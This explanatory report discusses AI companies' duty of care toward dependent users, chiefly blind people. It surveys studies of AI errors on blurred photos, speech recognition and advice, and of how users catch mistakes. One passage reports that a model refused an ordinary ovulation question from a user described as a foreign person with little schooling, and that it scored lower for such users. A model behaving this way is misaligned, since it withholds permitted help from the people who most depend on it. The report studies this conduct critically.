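# Duty of care toward people who depend heavily on AI outputs

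## The question, and what it means to depend on an AI output

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom one's actions foreseeably affect. Companies that offer AI products plausibly owe their users something like this duty. It is less clear how much care is enough (the "standard of care" in law), and whether the answer changes for users who cannot easily check an AI system's output or get the information elsewhere. Many blind, elderly, isolated and low-literacy people are in that position. Blind and low-vision people have taken up AI reading and description tools in large numbers, and much of the research on the subject is about them.

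Suppose a blind woman is alone at home with two medicine boxes of the same size and shape. She photographs one and asks an app on her phone which medicine it is. The app tells her the wrong name, and she takes the tablet. If her sighted neighbour got the same wrong answer, it would hardly matter, because he would look at the box.

*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes nearly this scene, as an illustration and not as a documented incident. A similar real case comes from a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) quotes a respondent who asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent caught the mistake because topical medicine isn't chewed, but a user would have no such clue if the AI gave the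 wrong name for one of two plausible boxes.

### The software and the companies behind it

A chatbot is a program that replies to what a user types or says, using a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, which a phone can read aloud. Blind people use general-purpose products of this kind through a phone camera or smart glasses. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) lists ChatGPT's voice mode, Google's Gemini Live and Meta AI as examples. Blind people also use specialised apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI.

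Alex Katsarakes explains in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) that these models analyse pixels and generate a statistically probable description from patterns in their training data. The probable description is usually true. But a model can also generate one from a blurred photo or a label half turned away, and the result may then be a hallucination, content that the model presents as fact but that neither its input nor the world supports. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) quotes an early tester of Be My AI who was very confidently told about an item that was not on the menu. Subtler errors are worse. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o, now an old model, for two weeks. One of the errors it describes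 as hard to notice is confusing a medicine dose of 100 mg with one of 200 mg.

Three parties are involved in an answer like that. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it to people in a product, and the user asks the question. For Be My AI, the developer is OpenAI and the deployer is Be My Eyes. According to the deployer's help page, *Using Be My AI*, the app sends photos and chats to OpenAI, whose model produces the answer. On the same page, Be My Eyes tells users not to scan medicines or read dosages with the app. The 2023 system card already mentions a similar warning, which also covered allergens and crossing the street. So if the woman with the two boxes is using Be My AI, she is going against the deployer's instructions. Whether the warning settles the deployer's responsibility is a separate question. Under the definition of dependence, her alternatives are what count,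 and the app offers one, a button that calls a sighted volunteer. Be My Eyes counts more than 10 million volunteers for about 1 million blind and low-vision users.

### Three quantities

Three things about a user's situation determine how much turns on a wrong answer:

1. the chance that the user catches the error before acting on it;
2. the harm if the user does act on it;
3. the value of the best alternative, meaning whatever the user would do without the product, including going without.

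A dependent user is a person for whom checking an AI output is costly, alternatives are few, or an error is hard to recover from. The "or" lets in a lot of people. It is usually more informative to ask how dependent someone is, and in which respect, than whether the person qualifies. The product's error rate is not on the list, because two people can send the same photo to the same app, face the same error rate, and run very different risks. (Multiplying the error rate by the chance of missing an error and by the harm gives an expected loss per question.)

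The subject is difficult because these quantities are reasons for different decisions. Errors that go unnoticed and do serious harm are a reason to withhold a product, while a poor alternative is a reason to provide it. All of these may well apply to the woman with the boxes.

Her chance of catching an error depends on how much time, money or help she needs to check the answer, and how much privacy she must give up. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a qualitative study, describes blind people checking AI tools by trying them first where a mistake would not matter, relying on their other senses, asking sighted people selectively and comparing several apps. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 106 visually impaired people, and many answers still mentioned the struggle to verify what the AI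 had told them. Whether people try to check at all depends partly on the stakes and partly on how believable the answer is, according to earlier research reviewed in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025). Believability is a poor guide to when to check, because it helps people catch absurd errors like the chewable ointment but not plausible ones like the swapped box.

A product can also come with a way to check its answers that may not help its users. The prototype document reader in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) attaches references to its answers, but this does not show that a blind reader can practically check an answer by opening a data file or going back to the original PDF.

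The harm from a wrong answer depends mostly on the task. One participant in the diary study asked an app whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app's answer was no, but a friend who happened to be nearby saw the mould. A wrong answer about the colour of a shirt would have done less harm, and one about a dose could have done far more. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions reported that an error had hurt them, against 9% of sighted users. Some of this gap is probably due to blind and low-vision users being less able to check the descriptions by looking. But 51% of them relied on the descriptions daily, against 9% of sighted users, and Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users also use the tools for more medical and financial reading. The survey can't separate the effects of these differences.

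Some pharmacies offer an alternative, a label with an electronic tag that lets a phone app read aloud the drug's name, dosage and warnings. According to AARP's *Talking prescription drug labels*, these labels generally cover prescriptions but not over-the-counter drugs, and the user has to be fairly proficient with the phone's accessibility tools. Another person is often the best alternative. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) points out that when a relative misreads a label, the error is usually visible and correctable, and the relative can look again.

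But relying on a human reader can mean giving up privacy. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people, some of whom used AI to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms, despite its limited accuracy, to keep the results private. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of description users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the image. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI if the image went to a technology company. For a pregnancy test, asking one's mother may be a worse option than using AI even if she would read it more accurately, so alternatives to AI can't be judged on accuracy alone.

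### What dependence is not

Vulnerability is broader than dependence. A vulnerable person is exposed to harm and less able than others to protect against it. A frail man of 85 who reads his own medicine leaflets and rings his own pharmacist is vulnerable, but he doesn't depend on any AI output. Dependence also differs from habit. Someone who asks a chatbot about the weather every morning doesn't depend on it, because they could look out of the window instead. A first-time user can depend on an app completely. Dependence doesn't require the emotional attachment some people form with companion chatbots either, though attachment can erode a person's alternatives over time.

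Dependence is most easily confused with overreliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. A familiar form of overreliance is automation complacency, in which people could check an automated system but do so too little because it is usually right. A dependent user may understand the system's faults accurately and still have to use it. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026), a paper by Johnson, Lewis and colleagues on disabled people's use of generative AI, describes this position in its title. A user can also be both dependent and overreliant. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is. Better information would help correct that misplaced trust, but it would do much less for someone who already knows the app makes mistakes and cannot tell which answers are wrong.

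### Verification disability and compelled reliance

Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, give two terms for this predicament. A system produces "verification disability" when it gives people no adequate means to test its output and adjust their trust. The idea comes from the social model of disability, which locates disability in the barriers around a person rather than in the person's body. On this view, the app, rather than her eyesight, disables the woman as a checker, because it returns an answer she has no way to test. A sighted person who receives the end product of a fully automated process without seeing what went in has the same disability. "Compelled reliance" follows when users have no reasonable alternative to trusting the output entirely.

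Verification disability concerns a user's chance of catching an error, and compelled reliance adds the condition that she has no alternative to the AI. Neither term measures harm. Compelled reliance is also an extreme condition. A user who can reach a volunteer at the press of a button is not compelled to rely on the AI, though she may still be quite dependent on it if she would rather not show a stranger her question.

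Elavsky and Bearfield also argue that trusting such a system is generally reasonable. If a model is mostly correct, consistently distrusting it produces worse results overall than consistently trusting it. Someone who ignores an app that reads nineteen out of twenty labels correctly gives up nineteen good readings to avoid one bad one. This weakens the argument that users who get hurt should have been more careful.

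But this argument gives every answer equal weight, and one doubled dose of a heart drug can matter more than nineteen correctly identified tins of soup. It also compares only always trusting with never trusting, and people have other options. The 19 blind and low-vision people whom Dey and colleagues interviewed tended to accept AI for tasks like drafting emails and to prefer a human for financial, medical and navigation-critical information. That looks sensible, but as Dey and colleagues observe, it assumes that users can tell in advance which questions will be high-stakes. Participants also found checking easiest when they already knew something about the content. The tool is therefore least trustworthy when people have no other way to check its answer, and they often ask because they have no other way. So the case for trust is strong for many small questions but weakens as the stakes of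 a single answer rise.

Elavsky and Bearfield illustrate all this with a game of telephone. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Claude Sonnet 4 a bar chart comparing wage theft in the United States with four other kinds of theft, and asked for a description. A fresh chat then drew a chart from the description alone, another described that chart, and so on, with the two models in different combinations. Details went missing along the way. The original chart put wage theft at more than 19 billion dollars, but ChatGPT's later versions gave exactly 19.1 billion. Claude's dropped the "more than" and rounded the smaller bars, so that 0.34 billion for robbery became 0.5. When asked for a description for a blind reader, both models credited an "Economic Policy Foundation". The data came from the Economic Policy Institute, whose abbreviation was misprinted as "EPF" in the original chart.

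Elavsky and Bearfield say this is not a controlled experiment. They used one chart, set out to elicit failures, and had no users, blind or sighted. A blind person normally asks for one description of one chart, whereas most of the lost detail disappeared only after several relays. The sessions therefore show what kinds of error can occur, but not how often. The invented foundation is also an awkward example, because a sighted reader who looked at the chart would have found "EPF", learned little from it, and could have missed the error too. These limitations don't affect the two concepts, whose validity depends on the reasoning behind them.

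### Four people who test the definition

A blind man who lives with his sighted wife can check a label just by asking her when she is home, so for most purposes he is not a dependent user then. He may become one when she leaves for work. He may also be one while she is sitting next to him, if he is holding a letter from a clinic and does not want her to know about it.

Suppose a sighted lawyer has ten minutes to file a brief and a chatbot has just supplied a precedent. She has the training and the database to check it, but not the time. Under the definition, she is dependent for those ten minutes, because the lack of time makes the precedent hard to check and a fabricated case would be hard to take back. This is true even though she could have started yesterday, since the definition describes the position a person is in, regardless of how she got there. Whether a company owes her as much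 as it owes the woman with the boxes is a separate question, and her training and her part in making the deadline tight presumably count against her.

A rich widower who lives alone asks a chatbot whether his new pills could be causing a dizzy spell. He can pay for any doctor in the country. If one will take his call tonight, he has a good alternative to the chatbot and is not very dependent on it, however lonely he is. If it is three in the morning and he has no number to call, his money is of little use for the next few hours. He also has no one at home who would hear the chatbot's answer and say that it sounds odd, and such company is hard to buy.

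The clearest case of the four is a farmer who cannot read and asks a voice assistant how much pesticide to mix into a tank. The right figure is printed on the drum, but he cannot read it, nor could he read a linked source. The nearest person who could read it to him is an hour away, and a wrong figure may ruin his crop or harm his health. Nobody would give him a diagnosis, but all three quantities are unfavorable to him.

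Dependence belongs to a person in a situation, with a particular question, at a particular time. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Everyday Uncertainty*, based on their research with blind screen-reader users. They place AI tools among the other applications, people and material conditions that together help or hinder access. This makes it hard for a deployer to identify who is dependent. A box marked "blind" in the account settings would cover the man whose wife is in the kitchen and miss the farmer. Deployers can't identify blind users just by looking at who uses a feature, either, since more than half of the 622 people who used AI descriptions in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey were sighted. Still, a diagnosis is decent evidence. A company whose app exists for blind people knows that most of its users cannot check a photo by eye, even if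 it doesn't know what other help they have.

### The possible answers

A company could apply the same release threshold and the same safeguards to all users. A release threshold is the performance a product must show before the company offers it, and a safeguard is any feature, rule or service that reduces the chance of an error after release or the harm it causes. Nobody would have to disclose a disability, and dependent users would lose nothing if the threshold were high enough. In practice, the threshold tends to reflect the typical user. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist whose group tests these models, told Hildebrandt that the images in standard tests usually come from sighted people and have a clear subject and an obvious answer.

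The threshold could instead be higher for dependent users, because more of the errors will reach them uncaught. Katsarakes, writing for the American Foundation for the Blind about automatic image descriptions, calls "better than nothing" a "dangerously low bar". But the people a higher threshold protects must go without the product until it meets that threshold. The people at issue here are adults, and keeping a product from competent adults for their own good is paternalism, which needs its own defence. Keeping one from children raises a separate dispute over what parents and the state may decide on their behalf.

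There is also a serious case for a lower threshold. A participant in the diary study asked about the buttons above his seat on a plane and got an inaccurate answer. It still helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he said that access to this kind of information could be "really life-changing". For someone who would otherwise have no help, a mediocre product may be a large improvement, at least for questions like his, where a mistake such as pressing the wrong button does little harm.

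The remaining option keeps the threshold the same and changes the safeguards. Dey and colleagues propose a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, and spoken signals when the system has low confidence. Such measures could also accompany a higher or lower threshold. Be My Eyes already does something similar, though it sorts by task more than by person. It offers the app to blind people generally, warns them not to use it for medicines, and lets them video call a volunteer. The woman with the two boxes can therefore use the AI for her soup tins and ask a volunteer about her tablets.

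## How often AI outputs are wrong for these users

A product can do well on a general test and badly for people who depend on it. The clearest evidence comes from photos of groceries and medicines. In a 2026 test, the best model identified 98% of products correctly when blind people's photos were clear, but only 75% when the photos were blurred, cropped or sideways. The evidence is thinner for speech, written English and personal advice, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

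The gap usually exists because dependent users send different inputs from the ones in the test. A model can also respond differently to two people who ask the same thing, and an answer that suits most people can be dangerous for the person who asked.

### Blurred, cropped and sideways photos

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI to describe images. About 69% would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, and 45% would do so for a medicine label, even though several of the apps warn against this use. More than 80% of the respondents had a university degree, so they may well be better than blind people in general at working around an app's faults.

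Two-thirds of respondents said that taking a good photo was the hardest part. A blind person can't check on the screen whether the label is in the frame, which way up the box is, or whether their hand moved. Some respondents also had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold the phone still. Seeing AI helps by beeping as a barcode comes into view, which one respondent called "a game of hot and cold", and Be My AI gives feedback on a photo after the user has taken it. But a warning that a photo is bad doesn't help much if the user doesn't know what to change. "Many of us have been blind since birth," one respondent wrote, "and how to deal with photos completely escapes us." Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo had failed.

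Garg and colleagues then tested four models on photos from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. They selected 1,859 photos that each showed a single packaged product, and recorded what the product was, its brand and its variety (such as the flavour or "low sodium"). They checked all 7,436 of the models' descriptions by hand and counted a description as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

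| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of photos that were only rotated, 84% of badly framed photos, 78% of blurred photos, and just 57% of photos that were both blurred and rotated. The two open models, Llama and Molmo, were much less accurate, but people can run them on their own computers and avoid sending photos to a technology company.

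Large lettering tends to stay more readable in a bad photo than small lettering. The models often identified the brand but not the variety, which is worrying for medicines, where the strength is often in smaller type than the name. They also guessed at what they couldn't read. Gemini, for example, described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. Small differences between photos could change the result. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of the cough medicine Mucinex when half of the "M" was out of the frame. In a second photo, still blurred and sideways but with the whole "M" showing, three of the four identified it correctly.

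The error rates that blind people meet in daily life differ from these percentages. The test overstates errors in some ways, because the marking was strict and the 25% of failures includes descriptions that merely left out a detail. It also allowed only one photo, while most of the people surveyed said they usually take two or three to get what they need. But the percentages are also too low in some ways, because Garg and colleagues left out photos that most human reviewers couldn't recognise. The test also doesn't cover expiry dates or ingredient lists, which they couldn't label reliably.

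Photos that people can't read may matter most when they show medicines. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Davis and colleagues, which found that only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages from the same collection were legible. Newer models have replaced all four that Garg and colleagues tested and may well be better at reading blurry photos. But when a photo doesn't capture the dose, any model can only ask for another photo or guess.

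### When the photo cannot answer the question

Karamolegkou and colleagues, who ran the survey of visually impaired people described in the previous section, also tested twelve small open models. Part of the test measured abstention, which means declining to answer when there is too little to go on. For this part, the researchers used videos filmed by blind and low-vision people and wrote 294 questions about things the videos didn't show. The only correct answer to these questions was that there was not enough information.

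The seven models that could take video answered between 7.7% and 17.7% of these questions correctly, compared with between 56% and 78% of questions about the colour, shape or number of objects. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video didn't show enough to tell.

Karamolegkou and colleagues then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when appropriate. Every model improved, but most still got no more than half of these questions right. Two improved greatly but also began to decline questions they could have answered. The instruction seems to have made those two less likely to answer in general, without making them much better at telling a clear video from an inadequate one.

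The scores on unanswerable questions may be somewhat too low, though answers such as "Amazon" are still wrong. The instructions for question writers suggested asking, for example, whether a certain object was in the picture. If the object is absent, "no" is a good answer, but the key listed only "not enough information" as correct.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions tend to get the most confident answers. This is his impression from the work, as the benchmark scored the models' answers but did not measure how confident they sounded. If he is right, this is a problem for blind users, because a confident tone is one of the few cues they have.

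The same tests also found gaps unrelated to poor camera work. The models recognised 52% to 70% of ordinary household objects in the videos, but only 21% to 44% of assistive ones such as white canes and Braille displays. They also did worse on questions about photos when the questions weren't in English. Qwen2-VL, which did best across 34 other languages, scored 62% in English and 45% in those languages. Some of that drop comes from the test itself, because human checkers found errors in about 16% of the machine translations they sampled.

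The researchers asked eight models to transcribe an image of Braille, and only one could do it to any useful degree. They then used a single graphics processor to train another model, Llama 3.2, on examples of Braille. Its score for matching the correct text rose from about 9 to about 85 out of 100, with most of the gain coming in the first 30,000 examples. So at least one of these failures took little computing power to fix, and it had probably persisted because the usual tests don't include Braille.

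All twelve models were small and are now old. Large commercial models were already better in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a blind person would get from a leading product today. Including unanswerable questions is still useful, because a test without them can't show whether a model declines to answer when it should.

### Speech with long pauses

Pauses can cause errors in a speech recogniser, as blur does in a vision-language model. Aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, makes speech slower and more halting. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Whisper added words that nobody had said to 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others.

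The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, which makes the invented text harder to suspect. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added several sentences in which he "killed a number of people". Koenecke and colleagues classed about 38% of the faulty transcripts as containing something harmful, including violence and made-up relatives or health conditions. Their explanation is that Whisper, like a chatbot, generates likely text, and may do so even when it has only silence or background noise to work from. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others.

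The half-point gap between people with aphasia and other speakers is small next to the gap for photos, but its size depends on the unit of measurement. People with aphasia said fewer words per recording, an average of 12 against 16. Whisper inserted made-up text about once in every 700 words for them and once in every 1,300 for the other speakers. Per minute of audio, the rate was lower for people with aphasia because their recordings were twice as long. The rate per word seems more relevant to someone who has a certain amount to say and needs it transcribed correctly.

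OpenAI seems to have fixed most of this. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had caused inventions in December 2023, only 12 still did, nine of people with aphasia and three of other speakers. The numbers are tiny, but they fit what one might expect, that an update helps everyone and most of the remaining errors fall on the group with the unusual input. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same 187 recordings, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had picked recordings that made Whisper fail. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) introduced a modified version of Whisper that also produced no harmful inventions on the problem recordings, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

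*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes Whisper as the system that people actually run, and points out that some newer speech models learned from its transcripts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 87% of clips that contained no speech, and that adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27%. An earlier test, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40% for the same version, so the rate depends on the clips. A clip without any speech is the extreme case, so neither the 87% nor the 40% is an error rate for a person who pauses, but the underlying fault is still present in a version that people use.

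### Education and English

In the cases so far, the input was harder to interpret. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) kept the question the same and changed who seemed to be asking it. They gave three models multiple-choice questions, each after a short biography of the supposed user, and compared the answers with the models' answers without a biography.

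Claude 3 Opus showed the largest effect. On 1,000 science exam questions, it scored 95.6% with no biography, 94.8% when the biography described a well-educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little schooling, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 stayed within a point of its normal score in this experiment, but lost two or three points with a different set of biographies of people with little schooling. The third model, Llama 3-8B, lost accuracy on the science questions with every biography in this experiment, including those of well-educated people, so the drop looks more like the model being distracted by the added text than discrimination against particular users.

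Some of Claude's lost points came from refusals. It declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. When one such user asked on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to the fishing and old cars in the biography, and suggested a doctor. It answered the same question correctly for the other users. A refusal is safer than a wrong answer, but the user must then look elsewhere, and a woman in a remote village may not have a good alternative.

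The biographies are the weak point of this study. A language model wrote most of them, and they are close to caricature. For example, Alexei comes from a "small village in Russia" and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?". Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the biographies may exaggerate their results. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way before asking a question, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could pick up much of the same information. Newer models had also replaced all three tested models by the time the paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

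Tests of newer models on related questions give mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The gap between the languages was at most 2.5 percentage points and not statistically significant. This is encouraging for Persian speakers, but it may not hold for those who phrase their questions less formally than an exam does.

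Less polished requests still seem to get somewhat worse replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help in more and less fluent English, then gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the replies, but poor organisation and a limited vocabulary did. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If the effect is steady, going from the worst to the best on a single aspect would raise quality by less than half a point. The replies were drafts and edits, so the study provides little evidence about factual errors. Another model graded the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

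There is also evidence that newer models still change their answers depending on who is asking. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested requests for economic guidance in India, changing only the user's demographic group. The guidance shifted by about 8% on average for Gemini 3 Flash and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7. These differences aren't necessarily errors, and some may be appropriate, but a user who sees only one answer can't know that a neighbour would have got a different one.

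Today's models may not lose 26 points when a user mentions leaving school early. The question is still open, because none of these tests involved people who have trouble reading. The farmer from the previous section asks about pesticide aloud, so the speech recogniser has to transcribe his question correctly before his education can affect the answer.

### Advice that would suit someone else

An answer can be accurate and still be bad advice for the person who gets it. If someone asks a chatbot whether it is all right to skip a few meals to lose weight, a cautious yes is probably fine for most people but could send someone who takes insulin to hospital.

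Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and money questions based on what people ask on Reddit, worded so that anyone could have asked them. They also recruited people with postgraduate degrees who said they had professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients who might ask these questions. The clients had low, medium or high vulnerability, and each was described by 14 details. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

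Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe the harm might be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It rated each answer once for a generic user and once when given a client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating dropped by about a point for health answers and hardly at all for financial answers. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose.

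In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's answers improve when users mention their circumstances. They added one, three or five details to each question, chosen either by what the professionals considered most relevant or by what ordinary chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings were much alike, so people do seem to know roughly what matters. The extra details raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave when it had no profile.

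The reliability of these numbers depends on o3, which judged the answers. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked its ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. They take some comfort from finding the same pattern for all three chatbots and both subjects, but o3 produced all of those ratings, so any bias it has would affect them all. For example, after reading about a client's debts, illness and isolation, o3 may rate an answer lower because the client sounds fragile, whatever the answer says. Some fall in the ratings was also close to guaranteed, because the professionals wrote the profiles to contain risks.

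The direction of the result is still plausible, and the insulin example is clear without a judge, but the size of the drop is much less certain. Also, not every vulnerable client is a dependent user, since someone with debts and a good accountant can have the chatbot's answer checked.

### What an average hides

Suppose an app answers 1,000 questions about photos in a day, 900 from sighted people and 100 from blind people. The deployer releases only versions that are right at least 96% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the groups is of the same order as the one Garg and colleagues found between clear and flawed photos.

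| | Sighted users (900 questions) | Blind users (100 questions) | Everyone (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18 wrong (2%) | 20 wrong (20%) | 38 wrong (3.8%) |
| Version 2 | 9 wrong (1%) | 25 wrong (25%) | 34 wrong (3.4%) |

Version 1 passes with a score of 96.2%, even though blind users ask a tenth of the questions and get more than half of the wrong answers. Version 2 scores 96.6%, so the deployer would reasonably think it is an improvement and release it. But it is worse for blind users, who now get about three-quarters of the wrong answers. The harm is probably even more unequal, because sighted users can often see that an answer is wrong.

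A high error rate for one group is easier to miss in an overall accuracy score when the group is smaller. If blind people asked only 10 of 1,000 questions, an app could get all 10 wrong and still score 97% overall, as long as it answered 98% of the other questions correctly.

Splitting the results by disability would reveal the problem in the table, but the figure for blind users is also an average. On photos taken by blind people, GPT-4.1 got 98.5% of the clear ones right and 57% of those that were both blurred and rotated. Someone with a tremor who can't tell which way up a box is might get results near the bottom of that range every day, while a practised user with steady hands gets results near the top. An app that only blind people use avoids the first problem because its average covers only them, but that average could still look respectable while the person with the tremor gets a wrong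 or incomplete answer two times out of five.

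## How often users notice the errors

A user who catches a wrong answer usually loses only a little time, because they can take another photo or ask someone else. In a 2024 experiment, blind and low-vision people caught about half of an app's mistakes, and they were nearly as sure of the wrong labels they accepted as of the right ones. The evidence on older people is less recent and more mixed, and the argument about people who read poorly rests mostly on reasoning rather than studies.

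Blind users may miss errors because they often have nothing to check an answer against. Some also trust machines too much, but well-trained people with good eyesight miss machines' mistakes too.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

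For some participants, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions that the system missed than the second. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

When watching for malfunctions was their only job, people did it very well whether or not the system was steady, so they were able to spot the failures. They seem to have stopped looking because they also had to attend to the steering and the fuel, and because people have little reason to keep checking a system that always behaves the same way.

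Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means letting a decision aid's output replace one's own look at the evidence. It leads to errors of commission and omission. If the woman with the two medicine boxes takes the wrong tablet because the app misnamed it, she makes an error of commission. If the app reads out a label but skips an allergy warning, and she doesn't look for one, she makes an error of omission.

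Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. Experts were complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate the problem. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions didn't prevent it. If experts miss errors with the evidence in front of them, a blind or elderly user's failure to notice one is weak evidence that the user is unusually gullible.

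Experiments suggest that people respond to signs that a language model's answer may be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A consistent, unsourced answer gives users fewer clues that it is wrong.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people decided whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. They used the aid less effectively than an ideal strategy would have, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. When people can't tell good advice from bad, they can ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice.

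### What a check costs

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance, which some researchers see as an unavoidable bias, is often a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits of leaving it to the AI. In their five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money on offer all affected how much people overrelied on it.

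*When Do XAI Methods Work* (2022) describes a similar experiment that the same researchers had already run with 340 people. Explanations reduced overreliance on difficult tasks, where checking the answer by hand took a lot of effort and checking the explanation took less. They did not reduce it on easy tasks, which people could do themselves without much trouble.

A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worth it when

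*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an app misreads one label in twenty, and opening the wrong tin of soup wastes ten minutes. A perfect check then saves an average of half a minute per tin. A sighted person can check with a two-second glance, which is worth it. A blind person who would have to spend three minutes on a call to a volunteer is better off opening the tin without checking, and so won't catch the error beforehand.

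Suppose the label is on a medicine, and taking the wrong one is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. A perfect check saves 50 minutes on average, so the call is well worth making. But if nobody is available and the only possible check is another photo of the same smudged label, which might catch one error in fifty, the check saves only one minute on average. Even when the stakes are high, a check is worth little if *d* is close to zero. The person can still decide not to take the tablet, if going without is safe.

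If this account is right, we would expect dependent users to check small things less often than other people do, check more as the stakes rise, and avoid questions whose answers they can't check. We would also expect them to check less as products improve. If the app misread only one label in 200, the perfect medicine check would be worth five minutes of the user's time instead of 50. The better app would probably still do less harm overall, but its users would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, so a deployer couldn't count on users to catch them.

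This explanation has gaps. Checking took mental effort in the maze experiments, whereas a blind person may have to show a stranger a private letter or ask a relative for yet another favour. Habit also seems to matter, since the burden of checking doesn't easily explain why people in the flight simulator grew complacent about a system that performed steadily, even when it missed a lot and checking would have been most useful.

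### Half the errors

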